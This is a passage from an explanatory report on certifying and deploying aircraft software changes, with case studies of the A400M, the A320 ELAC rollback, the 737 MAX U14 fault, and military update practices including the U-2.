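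The analysis also determines which regression tests to run to check that the change has not broken anything that worked before. Engineers run the revised spoiler tests on the target computer and then repeat tests of landings, aborted take-offs and sensor failures. Under the FAA's old order, components that the change affected but did not alter might not need their internal code coverage measured again, but engineers still had to test those components' interfaces and the affected functions.

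The system safety assessment may reveal a larger problem. A sensor that wrongly reports low pressure would now keep the spoilers retracted on landing. The wings would keep producing lift, which would leave less weight on the wheels and make the brakes less effective. When the Lufthansa A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, conditions in its landing logic had delayed the spoilers in much the same way. The engineers may decide to add a second pressure sensor, or to let the spoilers extend when the reading is missing or doubtful. Either decision changes the requirement, so they would have to restart the analysis.

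Security needs its own analysis, and a new data connection alone can make a change major. EASA's example is a new link between the network that controls the aircraft and a more open one, such as the airline's information network. According to the US Aerospace Industries Association (AIA, 2022), the security standard DO-326A describes change impact analysis in a way that does not fit the established processes for systems, software and hardware. A company may therefore analyse the same change twice.

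The added spoiler condition is a major change under EASA's guidance because it alters Level A code and does more than adjust a parameter. Changing the pressure limit from 2,000 to 2,100 pounds per square inch, within a range that engineers had already verified, would not be major on those grounds. It could still be major, because the classification also depends on how the change affects the function and how severe a failure of that function would be.

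Once the tests pass, the team updates the configuration index and the accomplishment summary. EASA, the FAA or someone with delegated authority then approves the change for the aircraft configurations that the applicant examined. EASA excludes all other configurations, including existing ones, so if half a fleet has an older braking computer, the applicant has to examine that combination too. The new version gets its own part number so that mechanics and inspectors can tell it apart from the old one during loading.

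### Why many small releases can cost more

Much of this work takes about the same effort however many changes a release contains. For each release, somebody has to write the impact analysis, rerun the regression tests, issue new records and arrange inspections. For example, before a test for certification credit, an FAA inspector may check that the files came from the controlled library and that the team followed the approved build and load instructions.

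In a simple model, a company makes *N* changes a year and groups them into *k* releases. Each release takes *F* hours of fixed work, and each change takes *c* hours however the company groups it. The yearly total is then *kF* + *Nc* hours. With illustrative values of 24 changes, 2,000 fixed hours per release and 100 hours per change, one yearly release takes 4,400 hours and monthly releases take 26,400 hours a year.

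In this version of the model, a single release always has the lowest total cost, because the model doesn't include the cost of waiting. Suppose the changes become ready evenly through the year and each finished change costs the company *w* for every month it waits. The average wait is 6/*k* months, which adds 6*Nw*/*k* to the total. The next table sets *w* at 125 hours. Its last column shows the effect of cutting the fixed cost to 125 hours per release.

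| Releases a year | Fixed work | Work on changes | Cost of waiting | Total hours | Total with the lower fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 18,000 | 22,400 | 20,525 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 14,400 | 8,775 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 | 17,400 | 6,150 |
| 12 | 24,000 | 2,400 | 1,500 | 27,900 | 5,400 |
| 24 | 48,000 | 2,400 | 750 | 51,150 | 6,150 |

Cost is lowest when the number of releases a year is the square root of 6*Nw*/*F*, which gives three at the higher fixed cost and twelve at the lower one. Because of the square root, the company has to cut its fixed cost to a sixteenth to justify releasing four times as often. A pipeline that halves the paperwork would justify only about four releases a year instead of three.

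The model leaves out some advantages of small releases. When a test fails, finding the cause takes longer after 24 changes than after two, and one late change can hold up all the others. Delaying an urgent safety correction also does far more harm than delaying an ordinary improvement, so the correction may justify its own release. But airlines have to install every release, which adds to the fixed cost. Umer found that short cycles increased verification work, which fits the model, although his project did not measure approval costs.

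One way to lower the fixed cost is to automate the documents and test runs used as evidence. The other is to design the aircraft's software so that a change affects less of it.

### Partitioning

Older avionics often gave each function its own computer, which kept a change to one function from affecting the others. Modern airliners run many functions on shared computers and rely on partitioning to isolate programs from one another. ARINC 653, an industry standard for the interface between these programs and the operating system, divides memory and processor time. The hardware stops a program from writing to memory outside its partition. The operating system gives each partition fixed windows in a repeating schedule and stops the program when its window ends.

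For example, a 100-millisecond schedule might give 40 milliseconds to flight management, 30 to a cockpit display and 10 to a program that records maintenance data, with 20 spare. If the supplier corrects the maintenance program and the new version still fits its allotted memory and 10 milliseconds, engineers have to verify that program and its messages, but they can keep the evidence for flight management and the display. If the new version needs 12 milliseconds, the integrator has to change the schedule and show that every program still meets its deadlines.

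Partitioning can also reduce how much assurance a program needs. The FAA gave the example of a navigation function whose loss is a minor failure condition but whose misleading output is a major one. If partitioning ensures that an operating system fault can only cause loss of the function, the operating system needs to meet only Level D. The applicant must also show that identical functions cannot all fail together with a worse result. The protection must meet the objectives for the highest software level on the computer, so the reduction depends on a mechanism that takes a lot of work to verify.

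The savings also apply only to the programs neighbouring the changed one, so the new spoiler condition would still need Level A evidence, however well the spoiler program was isolated.

### How a change can cross a partition

Programs in separate partitions still share hardware. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory that several processor cores may share. If a new version of one program uses more data, it can push another program's data out of the cache. The second program then has to fetch that data again from slower memory and may miss a deadline, even though its code has not changed and neither program accessed the other's memory.

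The FAA lists poor cache management, lack of partitioning and competition for resources among the foreseeable sources of software errors. For Levels A and B, it recommends considering runtime protection, because static analysis or probability estimates may not be enough. One such protection limits how often each program may access memory. Under the later circulars for multicore processors, AC 20-193 in the United States and AMC 20-193 in Europe, applicants should identify how programs can interfere with each other. Applicants who can show robust partitioning may verify programs separately. Others may have to test all the programs running together, and updating one can then require rechecking the timing evidence for the rest.

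A change can also affect other programs through their interfaces, because partitioning does not stop one program from sending wrong data to another. If an updated air data program starts sending altitude in metres while the display expects feet, the pilots see a false altitude even though the memory protection and the schedule work correctly. A smaller difference, such as sending a value every 100 milliseconds instead of every 50, is easier to miss in review and could still disrupt a control function that relies on fresh data.

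### Approving modules and reusing components

DO-297, published in 2005, divides the work on a shared avionics system among the supplier of the computing platform, the suppliers of the programs and the integrator who combines them. The platform and each program can be accepted separately, and the integrator then uses the evidence from those acceptances when showing that the whole system works and is safe on a particular aircraft. DO-297 also has separate tasks for changing a module and for reusing one. The FAA describes how to use DO-297 in AC 20-170.

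When a supplier updates one program, the integrator can therefore keep the accepted evidence for the platform and the other programs, but it cannot automatically keep the evidence about how the platform and programs work together. Acceptance of a module also does not give permission to fly with it, because a type certificate covers a complete aircraft design.

AC 20-148 offers a similar benefit for software that several projects share, such as an operating system. The developer can obtain a letter in which the FAA accepts the component's evidence, and later customers can use that evidence without repeating all the work. The developer must tell customers about the component's limits and any tasks they still have to complete. Frequent updates remove part of the benefit because customers have to assess each new version.

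The FAA allowed reuse of earlier evidence only if the evidence was unchanged, the new project did not require a higher software level, and the component received equivalent inputs and ran on the same type of computer in the same way. As an example of a significant change of use, the order describes moving an air data computer from piston aircraft, where it was approved for use below 14,500 feet, to a business jet flying at 50,000 feet. The program is identical, but the old tests provide little evidence of how it will behave in the new conditions.

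The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996 because of a fault in reused software. Its engineers had taken the navigation software from Ariane 4, where it had flown successfully. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and a number that had always fitted in its allotted memory became too large. The main and backup units ran the same software, so both shut down. Comparing the old and new code would not have revealed the problem, so an impact analysis also has to cover the conditions in which the software will be used.

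### Software that airlines may change themselves

Airlines can already change some aircraft software frequently without an authority's approval. The manufacturer designates part of a system as user-modifiable, and an airline may then change that part within set limits and by approved procedures. For example, an airline might choose which engine readings the aircraft reports to its mechanics.

The FAA approves the boundary around this software once, when it certifies the system. Under its 2003 order, an airline's changes were not allowed to affect safety margins, the aircraft's capabilities, the crew's workload or any other software. The protection had to withstand both accidental and deliberate breaches. The airline became responsible for testing and recording its changes, and altering anything outside the boundary could put the aircraft's type certificate at risk.

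An airline could run continuous deployment inside such a boundary if its approved procedures allowed it. Flight-control software cannot qualify, because changing how an aircraft responds to its controls alters things that user changes must not affect.

### Why navigation databases can change every 28 days

Airliners also receive new navigation data every 28 days. The data includes the positions of runways, radio beacons and waypoints, and the published departure and approach routes. Countries publish changes on a shared international calendar, and database suppliers issue a new edition for each date. Airlines can load each edition without a new design approval.

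This works because the authorities approve the process for producing the data separately from the software that reads it. DO-200B sets requirements for organisations that process aeronautical data, on matters such as accuracy, completeness, traceability and timeliness. A supplier shows the FAA or EASA that its process meets these requirements, and the authority then oversees the supplier instead of approving every edition. The flight management software stays the same, and its developers have already tested how it handles data in the agreed format.

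People can also look up the correct values for the data. If a runway has moved in the new edition, the supplier can compare the entry with the official publication. Software can list every difference from the previous edition, and pilots can check a route against their charts before flying it. Data errors are still dangerous. In 1995, an American Airlines crew approaching Cali in Colombia entered the letter R to select a nearby beacon. The database used that letter for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it. The crew lost track of their position, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

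Whether a flight-control law is correct depends on how the aircraft responds across all its speeds, weights, altitudes and possible failures. Engineers determine this by analysis and testing, because no official publication lists the right answers. Comparing the code with the previous version shows which lines changed but not how the aircraft will now behave.

A manufacturer that moves the control settings into a data file would still need new evidence for each new set of settings. DO-178C calls such a file a parameter data item and allows engineers to verify it separately from the program that reads it, if they first show that the program correctly handles every file that fits the agreed structure and limits. Ten gains with 20 possible values each give about 10 trillion combinations, and two values that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The FAA therefore generally considered it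 unacceptable to test settings like these only across their individual ranges, and it usually required verified sets of settings. A manufacturer could get several complete sets approved and switch between them.

### Lighter routes for small aircraft and drones

Authorities ask for less when fewer people are at risk. In Europe, owners of aeroplanes up to 5,700 kilograms and helicopters up to 3,175 kilograms can make "standard changes", which follow designs published by EASA and need no separate approval, but must not conflict with the manufacturer's data. Standard changes are better suited to installing common equipment than new software, for which no published design exists. For light sport and recreational aircraft, EASA also lets companies declare their design capability instead of obtaining an approval for it. In the US, applicants changing the smallest aircraft can usually keep to the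 rules in the original type certificate.

Software standards are becoming lighter too. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* cites an estimate that meeting Level C can add more than 150% to the cost of good consumer software. It also lists alternatives from the standards body ASTM, including one for testing the safety of the whole system and one for the dependability of drone software.

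The paper's process keeps the DO-178C objectives that matter most, that tools can automate, or whose results a team can reuse. It leaves out formal dealings with the authority and the strictest configuration controls, which could slow prototyping. Its tools mark the links between requirements, designs and tests when either end changes, so engineers can see what an edit might affect before they make it. The team tried the process on a system for disconnecting an autopilot and hopes that authorities will accept the process for some drones and small aircraft. The team expects high-risk drone and air-taxi operations to need DO-178C anyway, so a company that starts with the lighter process may have to produce the missing evidence when it begins carrying passengers.

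## Loading software onto aircraft and withdrawing it when it fails

After a new version is approved for flight, the manufacturer still has to send the file to its airlines, and mechanics have to install it on each aircraft, which earns no money while it is on the ground. This can take a few days in an emergency, or years if airlines distrust the new version.

### From the manufacturer to the aircraft

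Mechanics once changed an aircraft's software by replacing the computer or its memory chips. Most airliners now use loadable software, which mechanics can install without removing the computer. Airlines handle this software as numbered parts, and an industry standard, ARINC 665, sets the format. Each part number contains a code for the supplier and two check characters calculated from the rest of the number, so a computer can spot most typing mistakes. The part consists of the program's files and a header, which lists the files, their checksums and the types of computer that may accept them.

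Once the authority approves the spoiler program with the added hydraulic-pressure condition, the manufacturer first signs the software part digitally. Its signing software reduces the files to a short string called a hash, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single bit, and then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature matches these exact files and that someone holding the secret key made it. A plain checksum protects only against accidental changes, because an attacker who alters a file can calculate a new checksum for it.

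The manufacturer also issues a service bulletin, which lists the aircraft that may take the new version, any parts they need first, and the steps for installing and testing it. The airline usually decides whether and when to follow the bulletin. An authority can make the change compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legal order to correct an unsafe condition.

The airline downloads the part, checks the signature and stores the files in a controlled library. An engineer then compares the bulletin with each aircraft's records, because the approval covers only certain configurations. A mechanic carries the files to the aircraft on a portable data loader. On newer types such as the Boeing 787, the airline can instead send them over a wireless link to a storage unit on board, where they have no effect until a mechanic starts the installation.

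The mechanic loads the software with the aircraft parked and its electrical power stable. The receiving computer checks its hardware type against the list in the header, copies the files and recalculates the checksums. If the power fails halfway, the computer should reject the incomplete program, and the aircraft has to stay on the ground until someone repeats the load. The mechanic then reads the part number back from the computer, compares it with the approved configuration and runs the tests in the bulletin. The mechanic records the new part number, and an authorised person then signs the release that returns the aircraft to service.

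| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Files that somebody altered or forged | Files signed with a stolen key |
| Checksums | Data damaged in transfer | An undamaged copy of the wrong version |
| Hardware type | A program meant for another computer | Two programs that do not work together |
| Part number read back from the computer | The wrong version | Missing data that has no part number of its own |
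| Test after loading | A computer that fails to start or reports a fault | Faults that appear only in flight |
| Configuration record | A combination that nobody has approved | A fault in an approved combination |

### Why airlines do not install updates silently

Installing software on an aircraft counts as maintenance, so a qualified person has to do it, and there has to be a record that the aircraft was fit to fly afterwards. If an update were installed overnight without anyone noticing, as can happen with phones and some cars, the airline would be unable to prove which design its aircraft conformed to.

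There are also practical reasons not to install an update automatically when it arrives. An aircraft may be an hour from departure when the file arrives, or have another fault that makes the new version unsuitable. Pilots may need a new procedure before they fly with it. A channel that could replace flight-control software without anyone on the aircraft taking part would also be an attractive target, because an attacker might reach a whole fleet through it.

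Automation can still remove much of the delay. An airline's systems can fetch the file, check its signature, identify the eligible aircraft and fill in most of the record. A person then has to choose a time, start the load and sign the release. On a fleet with wireless transfer, these steps might fit into an ordinary overnight stop.

### What a trial on a few aircraft can show

Airlines sometimes install an approved version on a few aircraft first and monitor it for a while. This resembles a website's staged release, but the trial cannot replace the safety evidence.

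If an airline group installs a new version on 60 of its 6,000 aircraft, and each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the 60 aircraft will log 15,000 hours in a month. If no failures occur in that time, a common statistical rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the hours flown, or one failure in 5,000 hours. The guideline for a hazardous failure condition is one in 10 million hours. Supporting that figure would take 30 million hours without a failure, which the 60 aircraft would need 167 years to fly. All 6,000 aircraft could do it in 20 months, but this would expose the group's passengers on every flight to any fault in the new version.

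A month-long trial is long enough to find faults that occur often, such as a false warning on one flight in a hundred or a display that restarts after landing. It is therefore useful for checking reliability and getting pilots' opinions of a new function. Rare faults in unusual conditions, which cause most of the worry about flight-control software, will usually go undetected.

### Crews and mixed fleets

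An airline that updates its aircraft one by one operates both the old and new versions of the software for weeks or months. A pilot may fly an aircraft with the old version in the morning and one with the new version in the afternoon. If the two respond differently to the same action, the pilot has to know which one is installed, whereas a website's users rarely need to know which version a server is running.

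A crew could easily miss such a difference with the spoiler change, because the old and new programs behave the same way on a normal landing. They differ only when hydraulic pressure is low. The new program then keeps the spoilers retracted, so the aircraft needs more runway. A crew that remembered the old behaviour would discover the difference only while landing with low pressure. The airline therefore has to mark the version in each aircraft's documents, brief its pilots, and decide which version the training simulator should copy. It may find it safer to give crews one cautious procedure that works with both versions.

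Mixed versions also increase the number of configurations that engineers must control. If ten programs on an aircraft each exist in an old and a new version, there are 1,024 combinations. Nobody will examine all of them, so manufacturers approve particular sets, and airlines have to move from one approved set to another. More frequent releases would leave more sets in service at once, unless airlines also installed each release faster.

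### Security duties

An attacker who loaded a false program would bypass all the evidence supporting the genuine one. Separate sets of requirements address this risk at different stages. For design, DO-326A describes how a manufacturer should identify possible attacks, assess how they could affect the aircraft's safety, and show that the protections work. DO-355 covers the aircraft in service, where the airline has to look after its digital certificates, data loaders, ground computers and network connections, and train the people who use them.

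The EU's Part-IS rules have applied to aircraft design and production companies since October 2025 and to airlines and maintenance companies since February 2026. Each organisation must run an information security management system, which means finding its risks, assigning responsibility for them and checking that the protections still work. If it discovers an incident or a weakness that could seriously affect aviation safety, it must notify the authority as soon as it knows and send a report within 72 hours.

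A company can therefore have three days to report a security flaw and need many months to correct it. In ordinary computing, serious flaws are normally patched at once. A US directive of 2021, for example, gave federal agencies two weeks by default to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already using. For Level A software, the regression tests alone might take longer than that. Publishing a patch can also temporarily increase the risk, because attackers can compare the old and new files to find the flaw and then look for aircraft that still have the old version.

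Manufacturers can reduce this tension by separating the software that needs frequent patches from the software that controls the aircraft. Passenger Wi-Fi and airline applications run on separate networks, and a gateway limits what can pass between them and the control systems. If someone finds a flaw in a program behind the gateway, the airline may be able to close the connection that an attacker would use and keep flying while engineers prepare and verify the correction. This works only if the aircraft can operate without the connection. It also depends heavily on the gateway, whose own software may need patching.

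Security and rollback can also conflict. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can load software might install it. Phone makers prevent this by blocking older versions after an update. An aircraft that blocked them could not return to an earlier version if the new one turned out to be unsafe. Airlines dealt with most of the A320s grounded in 2025 by reinstalling an earlier version. It would be better for aircraft to have a list of older versions that mechanics may still install, from which the manufacturer can remove any version found to have a security flaw.

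### Three failures

Three cases show where this process can fail. An installation erased data, an approved version proved vulnerable in flight, and airlines rejected a version that the FAA considered safe.

| Aircraft | First known warning | When operators received a general warning | Interval | Immediate remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A400M | October 2014 | May 2015, after a fatal crash | 7 months | Check the data in every engine computer |
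| Airbus A320 family | 30 October 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 29 days | Return to the previous version or replace the computer |
| Boeing 737 MAX | November 2024 | August 2026 | 21 months | Follow a pilot procedure |

### The A400M crash of 2015

On 9 May 2015, a newly built Airbus A400M, a military transport with four propeller engines, crashed near Seville on its first flight, killing four of the six people on board. Soon after take-off, three engines stayed at high power and stopped responding normally to the pilots. When the pilots pulled the power levers back to idle to slow the aircraft, those engines dropped to idle and would not speed up again.

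Each engine had a computer that used calibration values specific to that engine to interpret its torque sensor, which measures the twisting force on the propeller shaft. Someone had accidentally erased these values on three engines while installing the engine software at Airbus. Without them, the computers could not interpret the sensor readings, and they restricted all three engines in a way that designers had intended for a fault in one engine. The aircraft could have flown on three engines, but not on the one that was unaffected.

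Reuters reported in June 2015 that the pilots would have had no warning on the ground that the data was missing, and that the first alert came at about 400 feet. In 2017 it reported, citing a Spanish investigation report, that the engine makers had warned Airbus and EASA in October 2014 that installation errors could erase engine data without alerting the technicians before take-off. Ten days after the crash, Airbus told operators to check every engine computer before the next flight, and to repeat the check after replacing an engine or one of its computers.

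Verifying the program could not have prevented this crash by itself, because the program was running without data it needed. The part number read back from each computer could still have been correct on all four engines. The software lacked a check that would prevent an engine from starting, or at least warn the crew, when the calibration values were absent. Such a check belongs in the software's requirements, and engineers can test it on a rig by deleting the values.

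Having four engines also gave less protection than it seemed to, because the same installation process had damaged three of them. In other maintenance, airlines guard against making the same mistake on several engines by having different people work on each engine, or by working on one engine at a time. An automated loader that repeats a wrong step on every computer would remove that protection, so loaders should check each computer's data separately against the record for its engine.

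Rollback would not have helped the crew, because they had only seconds or minutes and no mechanic could load software in flight. On the ground, reinstalling the previous version of the program would not have restored the values either, unless someone had kept a copy of them. To be able to reverse an installation, an airline has to save the aircraft's data as well as its programs.

### The A320 rollback of 2025

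On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 passengers went to hospital, according to Fortune (2025). Airbus traced the event to one of the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The computer was running software version L104.

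Airbus said on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. A fast particle that strikes a memory chip can turn a 0 into a 1. If the computer has stored 5 as the binary number 0000000000000101, changing the second digit from the left turns it into 16,389. Designers expect such errors and protect against them by adding check bits, comparing two calculations, or rejecting impossible values. Clive Dyer, a space weather specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation had been unremarkable that day and thought a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. The remedy is much the same for either source, because the software has to cope with a corrupted value.

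EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the same day, before investigators had established the cause. The directive described the ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor. EASA was concerned that the elevators could move without a command and, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to replace each ELAC that had L104 with one that had the earlier version, L103+, or modify it to that version, before the aircraft's next flight after the end of 29 November. The directive allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

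About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, needed action. By early estimates, about 5,100 of them only needed mechanics to reload the earlier software. The rest had older equipment and were expected to need new computers. Replacing a computer takes much longer because the airline has to find the parts. Mike Stengel, a consultant at AeroDynamic Advisory, told Fortune that a software change should take only a few hours and could be done between flights or during overnight checks. The airline SAS worked through the night and reported normal operations on Saturday. By Monday 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work.

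At three hours each, 5,100 aircraft need about 15,000 hours of work on the ground. Airlines did this work in a weekend because hundreds of maintenance teams worked in parallel. L103+ also already had approval and a service record, so nobody had to write, test or approve a new program first. However, Reuters reported that at least one airline did not have enough data loaders for all its aircraft.

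The case also shows the value of having an approved earlier version. A manufacturer that releases more often has more versions to return to, but it can use only those that still work with the aircraft's current computers and other software. If a later update had changed the messages that the ELACs exchange with another computer, mechanics might have had to revert that computer's software too. Going back also removes whatever the newer version had corrected or improved, so an authority has to weigh the old version's known faults against the danger of the new one.

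L104 had passed the normal approval process. Most aircraft needed only the earlier software on the same computers, so the two versions probably differed in how well they resisted corrupted data. Requirements-based tests would have exposed such a weakness only if somebody had specified the right response to a corrupted value at the right point in the program. Engineers can look for these weaknesses with fault injection, in which they deliberately change stored values during a test and watch the outputs. A pipeline could run thousands of these tests on every new version and compare the results with the previous version's. This would be one of the more valuable uses of automation, because a change can remove a protection without making any ordinary test fail.

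### The 737 MAX flight-management software

The flight management computer on a Boeing 737 stores the planned route and calculates the climbs and descents along it. One of its functions, vertical navigation (VNAV), makes the aircraft follow the altitude and speed limits in the plan. In versions 14 and 14.1 of the software, together known as U14, VNAV can become unavailable after a missed approach, in which the pilots break off a landing and climb away.

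The fault occurs only after an unusual sequence of events. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, published on 26 September 2026, describes a precision approach with the autopilot engaged, followed by a missed approach and a change by the pilot. According to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*, the change is to the programmed flight plan, and the guidance may then switch from VNAV to a simpler mode, such as one that holds a chosen vertical speed. The aircraft keeps flying, but the crew must observe the altitude and speed limits without VNAV. The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* repeats a more alarming account from Simple Flying, in which the autopilot partly disengages and the pilots suddenly have to take manual control.

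An airline told Boeing about the fault in November 2024. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, identifies the airline as WestJet of Canada and writes that the fault first appeared in operation, whereas The Jerusalem Post mentions a test flight. In February 2025, Boeing concluded that the fault was not a safety issue. It began a formal safety review only after operators had sent more information, and told all 737 operators about the fault in August 2026. Brooks (2026), in *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software*, dates Boeing's discovery to that August, although the airline had reported the fault 21 months earlier.

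The Wall Street Journal made the fault public on 26 September 2026, drawing on company documents. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX 7 on 3 August with version 14 installed. *Boeing faces potential 737 Max 10 delay as FAA reviews software issue* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the larger MAX 10 had been thought to be days from certification. The FAA convened a Corrective Action Review Board, a panel of its safety experts, to decide whether the fault required action.

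Flight testing had evidently not settled the matter. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* that the MAX 10 flew with version 14.1 during its certification tests, which amounted to 976 flights and more than 2,060 flight hours. Those hours cover many functions, and a test crew may seldom combine a missed approach with this particular flight-plan edit. A simulator connected to a pipeline could try thousands of such sequences overnight, once someone had specified what VNAV should do after each one.

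### Airlines that preferred the older version

Ostrower, who writes for the aviation publication The Air Current, reports from people familiar with the matter that US airlines had refused to install U14 for years before this fault became public. They objected to its numerous glitches and stayed with U13, which was almost a decade old. U13 has faults too, and the airlines told The Air Current that it was the "lesser of the two evils". Alaska, American, Southwest and United told CBS that none of their aircraft in service used the affected versions.

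New aircraft arrived with the new software installed, so Southwest and United asked Boeing for the earlier version, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports*. Boeing agreed to reverse the update on some aircraft. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* describes the rollback as a way to continue deliveries while operators refused the latest version.

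Whether this solution works depends on the model. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 can use either U13 or U14, but in October 2026 the MAX 7 and MAX 10 could use only U14, according to The Jerusalem Post. Those two models could not return to U13 because Boeing had never approved it for them. An aircraft type that enters service with a single approved version cannot be rolled back until a second version exists, so a manufacturer planning frequent updates should decide early which older version will be the fallback.

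On 2 October, the FAA's board found the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and "the indications to the flight crew are clear and unambiguous". The agency planned to give operators more information and later issued a bulletin that required no action from them. The Jakarta Post's *US regulator finds Boeing 737 MAX software bug 'not a safety concern'* (2026) reports that Boeing was working with airlines on a formal procedure for restoring the guidance. By mid-October, the FAA was preparing to certify the MAX 10 with the fault still present.

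The FAA and the airlines were making different decisions. The FAA had to judge whether the fault made the aircraft unsafe, and it may well accept a function that fails visibly if the pilots can still fly by other means. An airline also has to consider the extra work for its crews during a missed approach, when they are already busy, and the cost of training them for it, so it can reasonably refuse a version that the FAA would allow. Boeing also took a long time to tell its other customers, which gave them less reason to accept its first assessment.

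Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* on 4 December that Southwest could receive its first MAX 7 as soon as 14 December and begin commercial flights with it in the spring. The MAX 7 could use only U14 in October, so either Southwest has accepted the software it refused in September or Boeing has changed what the aircraft can use. Both companies declined to comment on the delivery.

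Boeing told the magazine Airways that it expected to release its next software update in 2028 and was trying to bring the date forward after hearing from operators. If the date holds, a permanent correction will reach airlines more than three years after the first report. A faster pipeline could shorten the time Boeing and its suppliers need to build and verify the new version, but it would not have shortened the 21 months in which Boeing judged the fault acceptable and most of its customers did not know about it. Airlines could have made their own decisions earlier if Boeing had sent them the first report, with its provisional assessment, in early 2025.

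## Frequent software releases on military aircraft

Armed forces can try updating aircraft software within hours because they approve their own aircraft. A US Air Force test team has changed the software flying a fighter jet and flown the jet again within hours, while airlines may have to wait until 2028 for Boeing's next flight-management update. Military results vary widely, however. The F-35's managers planned for frequent releases, but the fighter has fallen years behind schedule.

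### How armed forces approve their aircraft

US armed forces generally do not need FAA type certificates for the aircraft they own and operate, because each service has its own airworthiness authority. In the Air Force, a programme's engineers select the criteria that apply to their aircraft from a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, and show the authority that the design meets them. The authority can delegate decisions on smaller changes to the programme's chief engineer. Much of the evidence would be familiar to a civil applicant, since some military programmes also follow DO-178C.

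Civil and military approval differ most when a design falls short. A civil applicant has to correct the problem, show that something else provides equivalent safety, or obtain a formal exemption. A military service can keep flying the aircraft if an official with enough authority accepts the remaining risk. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a hazard that could kill someone is a medium risk if engineers judge it improbable over an aircraft's life, and the programme manager may accept that risk. If they judge it a little more likely, the risk is serious and a more senior official has to decide. That official can also consider the danger of not updating, for example when an enemy has a new missile that the old software does not recognise.

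This allows quick decisions, but the organisation that wants the aircraft also judges whether it is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An independent review found serious failings in the aircraft's safety case, and Britain then set up a separate Military Aviation Authority. Many European forces now use military rules modelled on EASA's Part 21, so their approvals resemble civil ones more closely than American military approvals do.

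### Continuous authority to operate

Before a US military computer system can run, an official must also accept the cybersecurity risk of running it by granting an authority to operate (ATO). These authorisations are often slow. *Outpaced*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces the delays to the legal basis of the process, its governance and the competing incentives of the people involved. It also examines why more than a decade of attempted reform has not removed the delays.

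The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) lets organisations avoid repeated authorisations. An organisation qualifies if it monitors its security controls in near real time, can respond to attacks as they happen, and builds its software with an approved pipeline design. The authorisation has no expiry date, but the department can revoke it if security deteriorates. The department's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* adds detailed conditions. For example, an applicant must already have an ordinary authorisation to operate with no high-risk findings, and a qualified outside team must try to break into its systems every year.

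These conditions concern cybersecurity. If the spoiler program from the earlier example came from a pipeline with a continuous authority, the authority would give some assurance that nobody had tampered with the program and that its components had no known security flaws. It would provide no evidence that the spoilers extend when they should, so the new version would still need airworthiness approval.

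A continuous authority to operate (ATO) may not even cover the aircraft's cybersecurity. When a pipeline sends software to a separate weapon system, that system has its own ATO, and the two organisations need an agreement on sending software to the system and returning test results to the pipeline. The department's example is a pipeline that supplies software to Navy ships, each with its own authorisation.

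### Ground software and the U-2

In the US military, a software factory is an organisation that develops software with its own pipeline. The best-known example is Kessel Run, which the Air Force set up in 2017. One of its first products replaced the whiteboard that planners at an air operations centre in Qatar had used to match tankers with the aircraft that needed fuel. The first usable version took about four months. Most of Kessel Run's software runs on the ground, where a planner can notice a bad result and correct it before anyone takes off, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly the Air Force could change flight controls. According to the Department of Defense, software factories have trouble securing steady funding.

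In 2020, the Air Force tried similar methods on the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft that first flew in the 1950s. Engineers packaged each program with the files it needs in a unit called a container. They managed the containers with Kubernetes, a tool web companies use to start, stop and replace containers across many computers. On 22 September, a U-2 flew with Kubernetes sharing work among four flight-certified computers. The U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Federal Lab achieves flight with Kubernetes* reports that machine-learning programs ran without harming the aircraft's flight or mission systems.

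The first code change during a flight came in October. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Performs First Ever Code Change On A Flying U-2* (2020) dates it to the 16th, but a correction in Air Force Times (2020) gives the 18th. Air Force Times originally described the September flight as the first in-flight update.

The program on the September flight recognised targets in images from the U-2's camera. It ran in a container, which Defense Daily reports prevented it from affecting other software on the aircraft. An error could have made the program misidentify an object on the ground, which would matter to an intelligence analyst but would not endanger the pilot. Containers usually share one operating system, so they do not by themselves guarantee each program its processor time. Partitioning on an airliner must provide that guarantee. Lockheed Martin, which makes the U-2, described its own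 work with Kubernetes as a way to cut software delivery "from months to hours". Even if the work succeeds, that reduction will apply to mission software, not flight-control software.

### The X-62A

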